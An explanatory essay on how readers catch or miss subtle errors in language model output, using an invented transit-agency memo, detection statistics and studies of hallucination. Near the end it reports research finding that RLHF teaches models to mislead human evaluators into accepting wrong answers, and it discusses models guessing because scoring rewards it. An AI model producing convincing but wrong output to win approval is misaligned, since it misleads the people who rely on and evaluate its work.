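# How users catch or miss subtle errors in language model output, and how passing it on makes the errors more credible

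## From a model's answer to another person's belief

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. People use them to draft letters, summaries, reports and briefings, and much of that writing goes on to a colleague, client or patient. A draft may be mostly right but wrong in a few places, and the person who asked for it may not notice the errors or look anything up. The next reader often sees only a text with a colleague's name on it.

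*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) observes that research has mostly studied the person who uses the AI tool. The work often goes to someone else, who does not always learn that a model had a part in it. A claim here is one statement in an output that can be true or false on its own. The sender receives a model's output and passes it on. The recipient gets it from the sender and may not know that a model wrote it. Checking a claim means comparing it with something other than the output, such as a source, a calculation or an expert.

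### How a model produces an answer

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write an answer, the program assigns a probability to each token that could follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers fit the model to a huge body of text, and post-training, in which they adjust it further, often to make false statements rarer. The basic procedure for generating an answer doesn't include looking up claims. Many products now add a web search to supply sources, but the model still composes its sentences in the same way.

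Such training produces fluency more dependably than accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with spelling and birthdays. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models rarely get it wrong. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, and a date that appears in the text once or never gives a model no pattern to learn. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three well-formed but wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Researchers use the term hallucination for content that a model states as fact but that is false or not supported by its source.

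Clumsy prose by a human author gives readers some reason to suspect errors, since people who write badly about a subject often understand it poorly. In a model's answer, the quality of the prose is a weak clue to accuracy. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 real questions about drug treatment and had three doctors compare ChatGPT's answers with those of physicians at Hannover Medical School, without telling them which was which. All three found factual errors more often in the chatbot's answers. One saw no significant difference in the quality of the language, while the other two rated the physicians' language higher. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the result is best treated as early evidence that polish and correctness are only loosely related.

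### Subtle and conspicuous errors

A conspicuous error is one that an ordinary reader notices from the text alone. A subtle error is a false, unsupported or misleading claim that shows no sign of being wrong to a reader who doesn't check it or already know better. Whether an error is subtle therefore depends on the reader.

The Association of Health Care Journalists, in *Watch out for fake, AI-generated medical information* (2023), describes a case in which researchers asked ChatGPT to convert a dose of a muscle-spasm drug from injected to oral form. The answer was off by a factor of 1,000 and cited guidance from two medical organisations, neither of which provides any. A clinician who followed it could have given a patient a thousandth of the dose required. A pharmacist who handles the drug knows roughly what a tablet contains and would notice that the dose was wrong. A patient would see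 a figure, a unit and two respectable names, and could not find the error however carefully they read. Even the pharmacist might well have to look up whether those two organisations publish conversion guidance.

Sometimes only one person has the knowledge to spot an error. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a review of research on AI and drug advice, describes a study in which 3% of the hospital discharge summaries written by a model included a medicine that nobody had prescribed. The doctor who treated the patient would probably notice the mistake, but the patient's family doctor, who reads the summary later, has no reason to suspect it. An omission can be even harder to notice because there is no wrong word on the page. ASHP, an American association of pharmacists, says in *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients* that a patient who doesn't know about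 a drug interaction may suffer a preventable side effect.

Differences also appear within a profession. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, pharmacy experts and pharmacy interns gave notably different scores to the same ChatGPT instructions for three medicines. Three medicines is a small sample, but other work points in the same direction. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists judged model answers to scholarly questions, and several faulted answers that misunderstood a basic principle or conflated two technical concepts. A reader who has never learned the two concepts cannot see that the answer has conflated them. Some wrong answers also included tangential background, which obscured the central mistake and made it harder to verify.

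The same reader's alertness also varies. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible.

### An invented memo

The following example is fiction. An analyst at a county transit agency in Ohio asks a model for a briefing memo on free bus fares for teenagers. The memo contains 40 factual claims, and 36 of them are right. The analyst is the sender; the recipient is the agency's director, who has to decide on the fares. These are the four wrong claims:

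| Claim in the memo | What is wrong | For a reader in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| "Port Harlan, Ohio's second-largest city, has run free buses since 2019." | There is no such city. | Conspicuous |
| "The two pilot routes carried 4,000 and 5,000 riders a week, 19,000 in all." | The parts add up to 9,000. | Conspicuous |
| "A 2021 evaluation of free fares for teenagers found that school attendance rose." | The evaluation exists, but it measured ridership and reports nothing about attendance. | Subtle |
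| "In 2024, 12 percent of households in the county had no car." | Twelve percent is the figure for 2014. The figure for 2024 is 9 percent. | Subtle |

A reader in Portugal might well accept Port Harlan, but anyone who takes in both halves of the sentence can spot the impossible total without local knowledge.

One wrong claim in ten is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, and does not estimate any model's error rate. But the general picture of a mostly sound document with a few bad faults has support. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated people delegating documents to models in 52 professional domains. Even the most capable models tested corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content over long workflows. The errors were sparse but severe, and they accumulated silently. These workflows involved repeated work on the same document, which is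 a harder test than a single memo.

### Five steps, and what can remove an error at each

1. The model writes the memo. An error that developers prevent here reaches nobody. They can improve the training, connect the model to a store of vetted documents, or have a person review the output before the user sees it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, class the last two as system-side responses, which act before anyone has to be sceptical. Abstention, an output such as "I don't know" in place of an answer, would prevent many errors too. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it: they award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no model can be free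 of hallucination on every input, and against that gloom it sets evidence that models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Better models should therefore make errors rarer, but a sender cannot count on a clean draft.

2. The sender reads it. What removes an error here is the sender's own knowledge and attention. Blanchard and colleagues describe two routes to doubt. One starts from the output, when something in it is implausible, inconsistent or at odds with what the reader already knows; the analyst catches the city and the total this way. The other starts from the kind of content, when a reader has learned that figures and citations deserve suspicion however good they look. Only this route leads to the evaluation and the car figure.

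3. The sender checks, or does not. A source can now expose what reading could not, though an attempt to check may fail. Suppose the analyst searches for the title of the 2021 evaluation, finds that it exists and stops there. She has made a check and the error has survived it. Had she opened the evaluation and looked for attendance, she would have found nothing and known. Doubt also has to come before the check for many people. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 11 percent of those who gave a usable answer about checking wrote that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. The researchers point out the weakness of that habit: it may pass over an output whose only errors are hard to detect.

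4. The sender passes it on. She can still delete a claim that she could not confirm, or add a hedge, which is wording such as "probably" that marks a claim as uncertain. She can tell the director which figures she compared with a source. She can also attach a disclosure label, a statement that a model wrote or helped to write the text, though a label alone removes no error. Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft employees what counts as good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of those who answered, 630 people, or 63.6 percent, treated reading and verifying as the minimum that a sender owes. That is a measure of what people expect from others, and it leaves open how often they do the same themselves.

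5. The recipient believes it and acts. The director may know better, look a claim up, or ask the analyst where it came from. He starts with less to go on than she did. He may not know that a model wrote the memo, and his trust in her may take the place of a check. If she has read the memo without checking it, she has corrected the city and the total, and he receives two wrong claims where she received four. Both of the remaining errors are subtle. A city that does not exist would have put him on his guard about the other 39 claims, and she has, with good intentions, taken that warning away.

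### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting or needlessly correcting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. An analyst with a low opinion of chatbots still overrelies on one if he forwards its faulty memo unread because it is late on a Friday. The paper traces the two terms to the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 typology, and says disuse occurs because people overestimate their own ability or have been put off by a machine's past mistakes.

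Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance, but *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm. Rejecting the whole memo takes no more discernment than accepting it, and an analyst who does so avoids four wrong claims but loses 36 right ones. She still has to brief the director, so she must work from memory and other sources, which contain mistakes of their own. If she keeps the memo and changes whatever feels wrong to her, she may turn right claims into wrong ones and end up with more than four errors.

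*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured both failures in an experiment where participants received advice from an AI system that was right on 75 percent of trials. They overrode the advice on 30.5 percent of trials, and most of those overrides were mistakes, with 20.8 percentage points falling on correct advice and 9.7 on incorrect advice. By subtraction, they followed correct advice on 54.2 percent of trials and wrong advice on 15.3 percent. They therefore responded correctly on 63.9 percent of trials (54.2 plus 9.7), compared with the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting everything. They rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the correct advice, but that difference was too small to make up for the correct advice they rejected. These percentages do not carry over to the analyst, because a person who reads a memo faces many claims at once, but the experiment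 does show that people can doubt often and do worse as a result.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A user who accepts everything from an accurate system may get good results, but is merely complying. Whether that distinction matters in practice depends on how much harm a wrong claim does. The analyst who forwards the memo unchanged gets 36 of the 40 claims right, which is hard to improve on. But the director's decision won't depend on their average accuracy. If he approves free fares because he expects school attendance to rise, he has relied on one claim, and the evaluation behind it never measured attendance.

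## The errors language models make, and which of them look right

The memo's wrong total and outdated car figure are both numerical errors, but a reader can catch the first with mental arithmetic and needs a newer source to catch the second. How easy an error is to notice depends largely on what a reader needs besides the text. The table ranks eight kinds of error on that basis, from easiest to hardest to notice. The ranking is a judgement, not an experimental result, and a reader's own knowledge can change it. All eight examples are fictional, and three come from the memo.

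| Kind of error | Example | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference | "Ridership rose after fares fell, so the lower fares caused the rise." | The text, read with care |
| Wrong date, number or unit | "The two pilot routes carried 4,000 and 5,000 riders a week, 19,000 in all." | Sometimes the text alone, otherwise a source for the figure |
| Invented person, work or source | A quotation from the director of an "Ohio Fare Institute" that does not exist | A search for the name |
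| Outdated fact | "In 2024, 12 percent of households in the county had no car." | A source for the right year |
| Real source that does not support the claim | "A 2021 evaluation found that school attendance rose." | The relevant pages of the source |
| Answer about a file the model never read | A summary of a consultant's report, composed from its title | The file |
| Summary that omits a qualification | "Free fares raised ridership by 20 percent," where the source adds "in the summer months" | The source, read for what the summary leaves out |
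| Assumption slipped into an argument | "Since teenagers who ride free would otherwise travel by car, traffic will fall." | Knowledge of the subject, or the habit of asking what an argument depends on |

Readers can spot an invalid inference from the answer alone because it states both the premises and the conclusion. If an answer credits a change to lower fares, for example, a reader can ask what else changed when the fares fell. Contradictions within an answer are just as visible. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, scientists judged a model's answers about papers they had written themselves, and one answer named a theme common to "all three papers" when the question covered four.

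Readers can spot a wrong number only when something nearby contradicts it. Another answer in the same research gave the difference between a calculation and an experiment as up to 16 percent, but the paper's range was 1 to 14 percent. Sixteen is as believable as fourteen, so a reader would have to find the comparison in the paper to catch the error.

A search usually exposes an invented person or organisation, but the reader has to doubt the name first. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested how readily models supply facts about things that don't exist. They made up 100 names, some absurd, such as the National Archive of Future Events, and some believable, such as the Valdora Strait, which gives a reader no reason for doubt. They asked each model for every fact it knew about the subject and told it to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 invented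 facts for 22 of the 100 names, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

Invented details are harder to notice when they are attached to a real paper. The model in the expert research often gave a real paper the wrong authors, journal or identifying number, and it cited page 13 of a ten-page article. Of the ten scientists who later tested the researchers' list of errors, only one noticed invented citation details unprompted, because the answer got that scientist's own name wrong.

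Searching for an outdated fact can make the error more credible. If the analyst looks up the county's car figure, she may find a page from 2014 that gives exactly 12 percent and be reassured. Sources confirm the claim because it was once true. She needs to check the year as well as the number.

If a claim misreports a real source, searching for the source's title won't reveal the error, as with the claim about the 2021 evaluation. When one scientist asked about the modelling approaches in three real papers, the model repeatedly matched the papers' years with the wrong contents. Only someone who knew the papers or opened them could spot the error.

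Language models can produce answers about text they never received, because a product may pass them only part of a document. In the expert research, the software selected up to 60 sentences that resembled the question, and the model composed its answer from those. One answer included the false claim that a paper gave no specific numerical results, which were in a table on page 8. The same can happen when a link fails to open or a scanned page contains no readable text. The user who sent the file could easily check it and find the error, but she probably asked for a summary to avoid reading it.

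Omissions give readers no false statement to doubt, and they may also be very common. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 test sets. A language model compared each wrong answer with correct ones where these were available, identified its first major error and sorted the errors into 17 categories. The most frequent category was leaving out a required element, which made up 15.6 percent of failures and occurred in 82 of the 83 models. Factual errors made up 5.7 percent.

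In one of their examples, a model was asked what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. It correctly named the active ingredient and described the drug's uses and side effects, but it left out the inactive ingredients, which include lactose. A patient who can't tolerate lactose would see nothing wrong with the answer. The percentages come from tests, many of them in mathematics and programming, so they don't show how common each type of error is in a memo that consists mostly of factual claims. The models the researchers name date mainly from 2024 and early 2025.

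Misreading the task was the second most common error in ErrorAtlas, at 11.5 percent, and every claim in the resulting answer can be true. A scientist in the expert research asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which bend light by diffraction, and got a description of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked."

Assumptions come last in the table because they look like part of the reasoning. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in reply to three research-level questions, and all eight failed. An automated search matched 16 of the proofs' 22 citations to real papers and left six unresolved, and the researchers confirmed no fabrication. But every proof depended on at least one substantial claim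 with neither a proof nor a citation. In one, the model called the equivalence of two mathematical objects "a fundamental result" of the field. The equivalence fails in three dimensions, which is what the question was testing. The later steps followed correctly from the false claim, so a reader who checked only those steps would have found no error.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried to detect such premises automatically. A program looked for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a second model judged whether the sentence needed support. This caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. The other four made the assumption without any such phrase, for instance by applying a real theorem where its conditions don't hold. Eight proofs by a mid-tier model are a very small sample, but the same kind of error occurs outside mathematics. For example, the claim that teenagers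 who ride free would otherwise travel by car sounds like background knowledge, though some of them might have walked or stayed at home.

### Why models guess

Many of these errors occur when a model lacks a fact and supplies one anyway. Kalai and colleagues trace this to both stages of training. After pretraining, a model can't tell true statements from false ones about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, so it will produce some false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

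Post-training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but the usual tests give no more credit for a blank than for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues liken the model to a student facing a hard exam. Suppose the exam is multiple-choice, with four options and one point per question. A student who has no idea about 100 of the questions would score 0 on them by leaving them blank and about 25 by guessing at random. Guessing would also produce about 75 wrong answers, but these score the same as blanks. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 attempts, has a higher expected score than a blank. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will tend to keep the version that guesses.

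A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn one point and a wrong one cost *k* points, and let *q* be the probability that the model's guess is right. On average the guess then earns

*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)

points, compared with zero for abstaining. The guess pays only if *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Without a penalty, any chance at all is worth taking. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with a penalty of three points the threshold rises to 75 percent.

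In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a test around the one-point penalty. They acknowledge that a model abstaining on every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they compared at the test's launch.

The exam argument explains how developers could end up with models that guess, but it is harder to establish how much of the guessing comes from scoring. A model may also guess because it misjudges its own chance of being right. Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if confident, and added that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, still gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining on 81 percent of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Either a trained habit of guessing or poor self-assessment would produce that result. In either case, a sender who adds "say if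 you don't know" to her request can't rely on the model to do so.

### What search and supplied documents change

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the web or the user's documents for passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the question. This helps most with errors caused by missing knowledge. A current page can replace an outdated figure, and a model that is given a source is less likely to invent one.

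Evidence from medical research suggests that larger models can produce far fewer fabrications and distortions than smaller ones. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on the full text of 24 papers about a virus that might cause breast cancer, comparing 75 long answers from each model with the combined answers of three experts. It found no fabrications or distortions in the answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two in those from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and seven in those from GPT-5 Nano.

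The researchers counted 67 omissions by GPT-5 and 68 by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard was strict, because the models were compared with the experts' combined answers, and no single expert had made all of those points. Many of the omissions were minor, and the models also made points that the papers supported and the experts had left out. But some omissions mattered, such as not commenting on whether a study's sample was adequate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the papers more favourably than the experts did. An analyst who relied on such a summary might describe a weak study accurately to her director without indicating that it was weak.

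Retrieval also depends on some prior knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand an acronym to search for it efficiently. The model in the expert research, Mixtral-8x7B, had passages from the scientists' papers, yet it expanded the "BVI" in "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" and built an explanation around the wrong term. It was instructed to use only the supplied papers, but when they didn't contain an answer, it drew on its training. Mixtral is a small, old model, and the largest current models probably make this mistake less often.

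Even with perfect retrieval, a model may still rely on an unsupported premise. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee accept that access to the real literature would plausibly reduce invented citations, but they note that a model could still make claims without citing anything. If a search tool gave the model the 2024 car figure and the text of the 2021 evaluation, both of the memo's subtle errors might disappear. The argument could still include the assumption about how teenagers would otherwise travel, because nothing would prompt the model to look it up.

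### How often models are wrong

An error rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to measure what a model knows without search or other tools. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program generated the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. The aim was to have questions that only an expert could answer. In one, the model has to give the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly right.

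The test sorts answers into four groups: correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstentions (*a*). Three measures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68.4 percent and a hallucination rate of 70 percent on 1,000 questions. It answers 684 correctly and gives wrong answers to 70 percent of the other 316, or about 221. That is about 22 percent of all the questions, so someone who read the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly would overestimate that share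 more than threefold.

These are close to the real figures for a leading model. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. The difference, 22 percent, is its share of wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. The table compares these two with two models from the 2025 launch. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the figures, and the rest follow from the definitions.

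| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 version | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 version | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Percentages are rounded, so a row may not add up to exactly 100. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but gives almost five times as many wrong answers. The more useful figure for a reader is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which is about 24 percent for Fable 5.1 and 7 percent for Carbon, leaving partial answers aside. A sender who will check every claim might prefer Fable 5.1, but one who won't is safer with Carbon because it more often leaves a gap she can see.

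Neither figure predicts how many errors a memo will contain. The questions are hard by design, while many claims in a memo are common knowledge, and an analyst's product may well have web search. The test also barely measures errors from outdated facts, since fewer than 2 percent of the original questions concern information that first became available in 2025. Memorised answers don't seem to distort the results much. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

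In a memo, unlike a quiz, the model also chooses which facts to include. Giordano and Razniewski's main test is closer to writing a memo. They asked 20 models for everything they knew about 500 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, then had another model compare a sample of the statements with Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents per subject. These texts supported 67 percent of the sampled statements by GPT-5.4, which had the best balance of accuracy and coverage. Some of the other 33 percent may have been true but missing from the texts.

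Other claims were plainly wrong. In a preliminary run, GPT-5.4 wrote that the architect Bruce Goff designed the Donald L. Conner House and that it was in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference text contradicted both claims. Goff was a real architect and Norman is a real city, so the sentence would look ordinary in a guidebook.

More reasoning did not reliably help. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, it made about twice as many statements per subject and covered more of the reference material, but the share of its statements that were supported fell from 71 to 54 percent. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the setting made little difference to overall performance.

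### Whether better models make less visible errors

People sometimes claim that as models improve, the errors that remain are harder to see. This could be partly because subtle errors become a larger share of the total. Suppose a better model drafts the memo and avoids the imaginary city, the impossible total and the false claim about attendance, leaving only the wrong car figure. Subtle errors now make up all of the errors instead of half, though there is one instead of two. The director is better off, but he gets no more warning than he did when the analyst removed the obvious errors herself. The share of subtle errors rises only if improvement removes conspicuous errors faster than subtle ones, and there is little evidence that it does.

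The better supported part of the claim is that errors have become rarer. The highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39 percent at launch to 68 percent on v1.1, even though the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. Less is known about the mix of errors. In the breast cancer research, GPT-5 Nano made seven fabrications or distortions and 66 omissions, while the larger GPT-5 made no fabrications or distortions and 67 omissions. This fits the claim, but seven is a small number, and a distorted account of a paper can be as hard to notice as an omission.

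Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made far fewer errors of calculation and incomplete reasoning than the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash. A careful reader can often find such errors in the text itself, so this result also fits the claim, but both models are old.

In one comparison on mathematical proofs, by contrast, the stronger systems made errors that were easier to discover. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on three questions from First Proof, a set of ten research problems on which mathematicians had already tested stronger systems, including GPT 5.2 Pro. Gemini failed mostly by relying on unsupported premises. The stronger systems cited lemmas that don't exist and, in at least one case, apparently an entire invented paper. An invented reference is easier to expose than a hidden assumption. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee can't tell whether the difference comes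 from the models or from their choice of three questions.

All of these comparisons classify errors by type, so how easily readers notice the errors has to be inferred. A direct test would show readers text from successive models, without saying which model wrote it, and count how many errors they catch. It would also have to report how many errors readers miss per document, because that number can fall even when the share they miss rises.

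## Why readers miss errors in fluent text

The number of errors a reader catches is a poor measure of how well she can tell true claims from false ones, because she could catch every error by flagging every claim as suspect before checking any of them. Signal detection theory separates her ability from her willingness to flag. Psychologists use it to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, such as a tumour on a scan. For someone reading a memo, the signal is a false claim.

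### Sensitivity and threshold

Two rates describe a reader's performance:

- Hit rate (*H*) = false claims she flags / all false claims
- False alarm rate (*F*) = true claims she flags / all true claims

The theory assumes that each claim arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reader flags it if her suspicion passes a threshold. False claims arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap, so she will make mistakes wherever she sets the threshold. Her sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it follows from the two rates:

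*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reader with a *d′* of 0 flags true and false claims equally often. If she lowers her threshold for flagging, she flags more of both, and *d′* stays the same.

Suppose the analyst flags 60 percent of false claims and 30 percent of true ones. Her *d′* is 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78, so she has some ability to tell them apart. But once she has corrected Port Harlan and the impossible total, only two of the memo's 40 claims are false. On average, she will flag 1.2 of those two and 11.4 of the 38 true claims. Only about one in ten of those 12.6 flags marks a real error. If each flagged claim takes five minutes to look up, she will spend over 50 minutes for every error she finds. Most of her searches will confirm that the model was right, so flagging will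 soon feel pointless to her.

A different threshold doesn't solve her problem. In each row of this table she has the same *d′* of 0.78:

| Threshold | False claims flagged, of 2 | True claims flagged, of 38 | Share of flags that mark an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8 | 26.3 | 6% |
| Middle | 1.2 | 11.4 | 10% |
| High | 0.4 | 1.9 | 17% |

She would need a *d′* of about 2.1 to catch 60 percent of the false claims and have half of her flags be correct.

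The arithmetic depends on everyone agreeing which claims are false, and in practice they may not. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which one automated judge read the same 100 clinical notes under two definitions of a hallucination and measured rates of 35.2 percent and 9.1 percent. In another comparison it cites, clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the reviewer may have counted things the clinicians considered harmless.

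### How well untrained readers do

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of GPT-3.5's answers from 1 to 5. For each of 54 general questions, GPT-3.5 generated a genuine answer, then a version with subtle fabrications and a version with blatant ones. For example, one question was what colour the sun is when viewed from space. The genuine answer was white, the subtle fabrication was "a pale violet hue", and the blatant one was neon green, "a closely guarded secret of space agencies". Each participant rated six answers of each kind.

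The average ratings were 3.99 for genuine answers, 3.21 for subtle fabrications and 2.43 for blatant ones. Participants could tell the three apart to some extent, but their average rating for subtle fabrications was still on the accurate side of the scale's midpoint. They correctly identified 72 percent of the genuine answers, 53 percent of the blatant fabrications and only 29 percent of the subtle ones. Asked what made an answer look like a hallucination, 71 percent of participants mentioned claims they couldn't verify, and 58 percent mentioned errors of logic, which subtle errors often don't contain.

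About half of the participants saw a notice that the answers might contain inaccurate information. The notice lowered the average rating of subtle fabrications from 3.29 to 3.13 on a five-point scale and left the rating of genuine answers almost unchanged. This suggests that it made people slightly better at telling the two apart, since a general rise in suspicion would have lowered both ratings. The notice had no significant effect on how often people clicked "share".

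The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of any model, because GPT-3.5 is obsolete and made up the errors on request. Catching errors was in some ways easier for its readers than it is in ordinary work, because two thirds of the answers were false and the researchers asked about accuracy every time, which nobody does for the analyst's 40 claims.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence, which participants didn't see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

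Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, these figures correspond to a *d′* of about 0.3 to 0.4 for the participants and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models.

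The invented analyst, with a *d′* of 0.78, is thus a better reader than the participants, whose *d′* was 0.35. If hers were that low, she would have to flag 46 percent of the true claims to catch 60 percent of the false ones. Only about one flag in 16 would then mark an error, not much better than the one in 20 she would get by flagging claims at random. But the experiment used hard questions, on which the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. Someone who works in public transport should do better on a memo about bus fares.

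### Fluent, confident wording

Psychologists call a statement fluent when people can take it in easily, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 1999 report by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz that the ease of perceiving a statement affects whether people judge it true. They also cite a 2015 report by Lisa Fazio and colleagues that knowledge doesn't protect people against illusory truth, the tendency to find repeated statements more believable. People in cooperative conversation seldom ask themselves whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, as Blanchard and colleagues also point out, and a well-written memo offers few prompts.

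Length has a similar effect. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of language model explanations. The shortest stated only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words, while the longest typically ran to between 64 and 115 words. Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. Readers seem to have responded mainly to the number of words, even though some of the added words could have exposed a wrong answer.

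Confident wording is an unreliable sign of strong evidence because it also depends on how the user frames the request, as Okumura (2026) found in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. Okumura gave four recent models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, six scenarios in which two things were correlated but the data couldn't show that one caused the other. The models withheld a causal conclusion in at least 91.7 percent of trials when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in at most 18.3 percent when it called for practical advice on the same data.

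An analyst who asks a model for a briefing memo may get "free fares raised ridership," while a researcher would also get three other possible causes. The caveats are missing because she asked for practical advice, so she would be wrong to take their absence as a sign of strong evidence. A short prompt to reconsider the causal relationship restored the caution in at least 71.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, but she would first have to suspect that something was missing.

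### Training on people's approval

Training might also make wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will rate highly. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, RLHF rewards them.

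Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer; the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and a passage too long to read in full in that time. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward based on judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward based on general user preferences. This is how often the evaluators accepted a wrong output:

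| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

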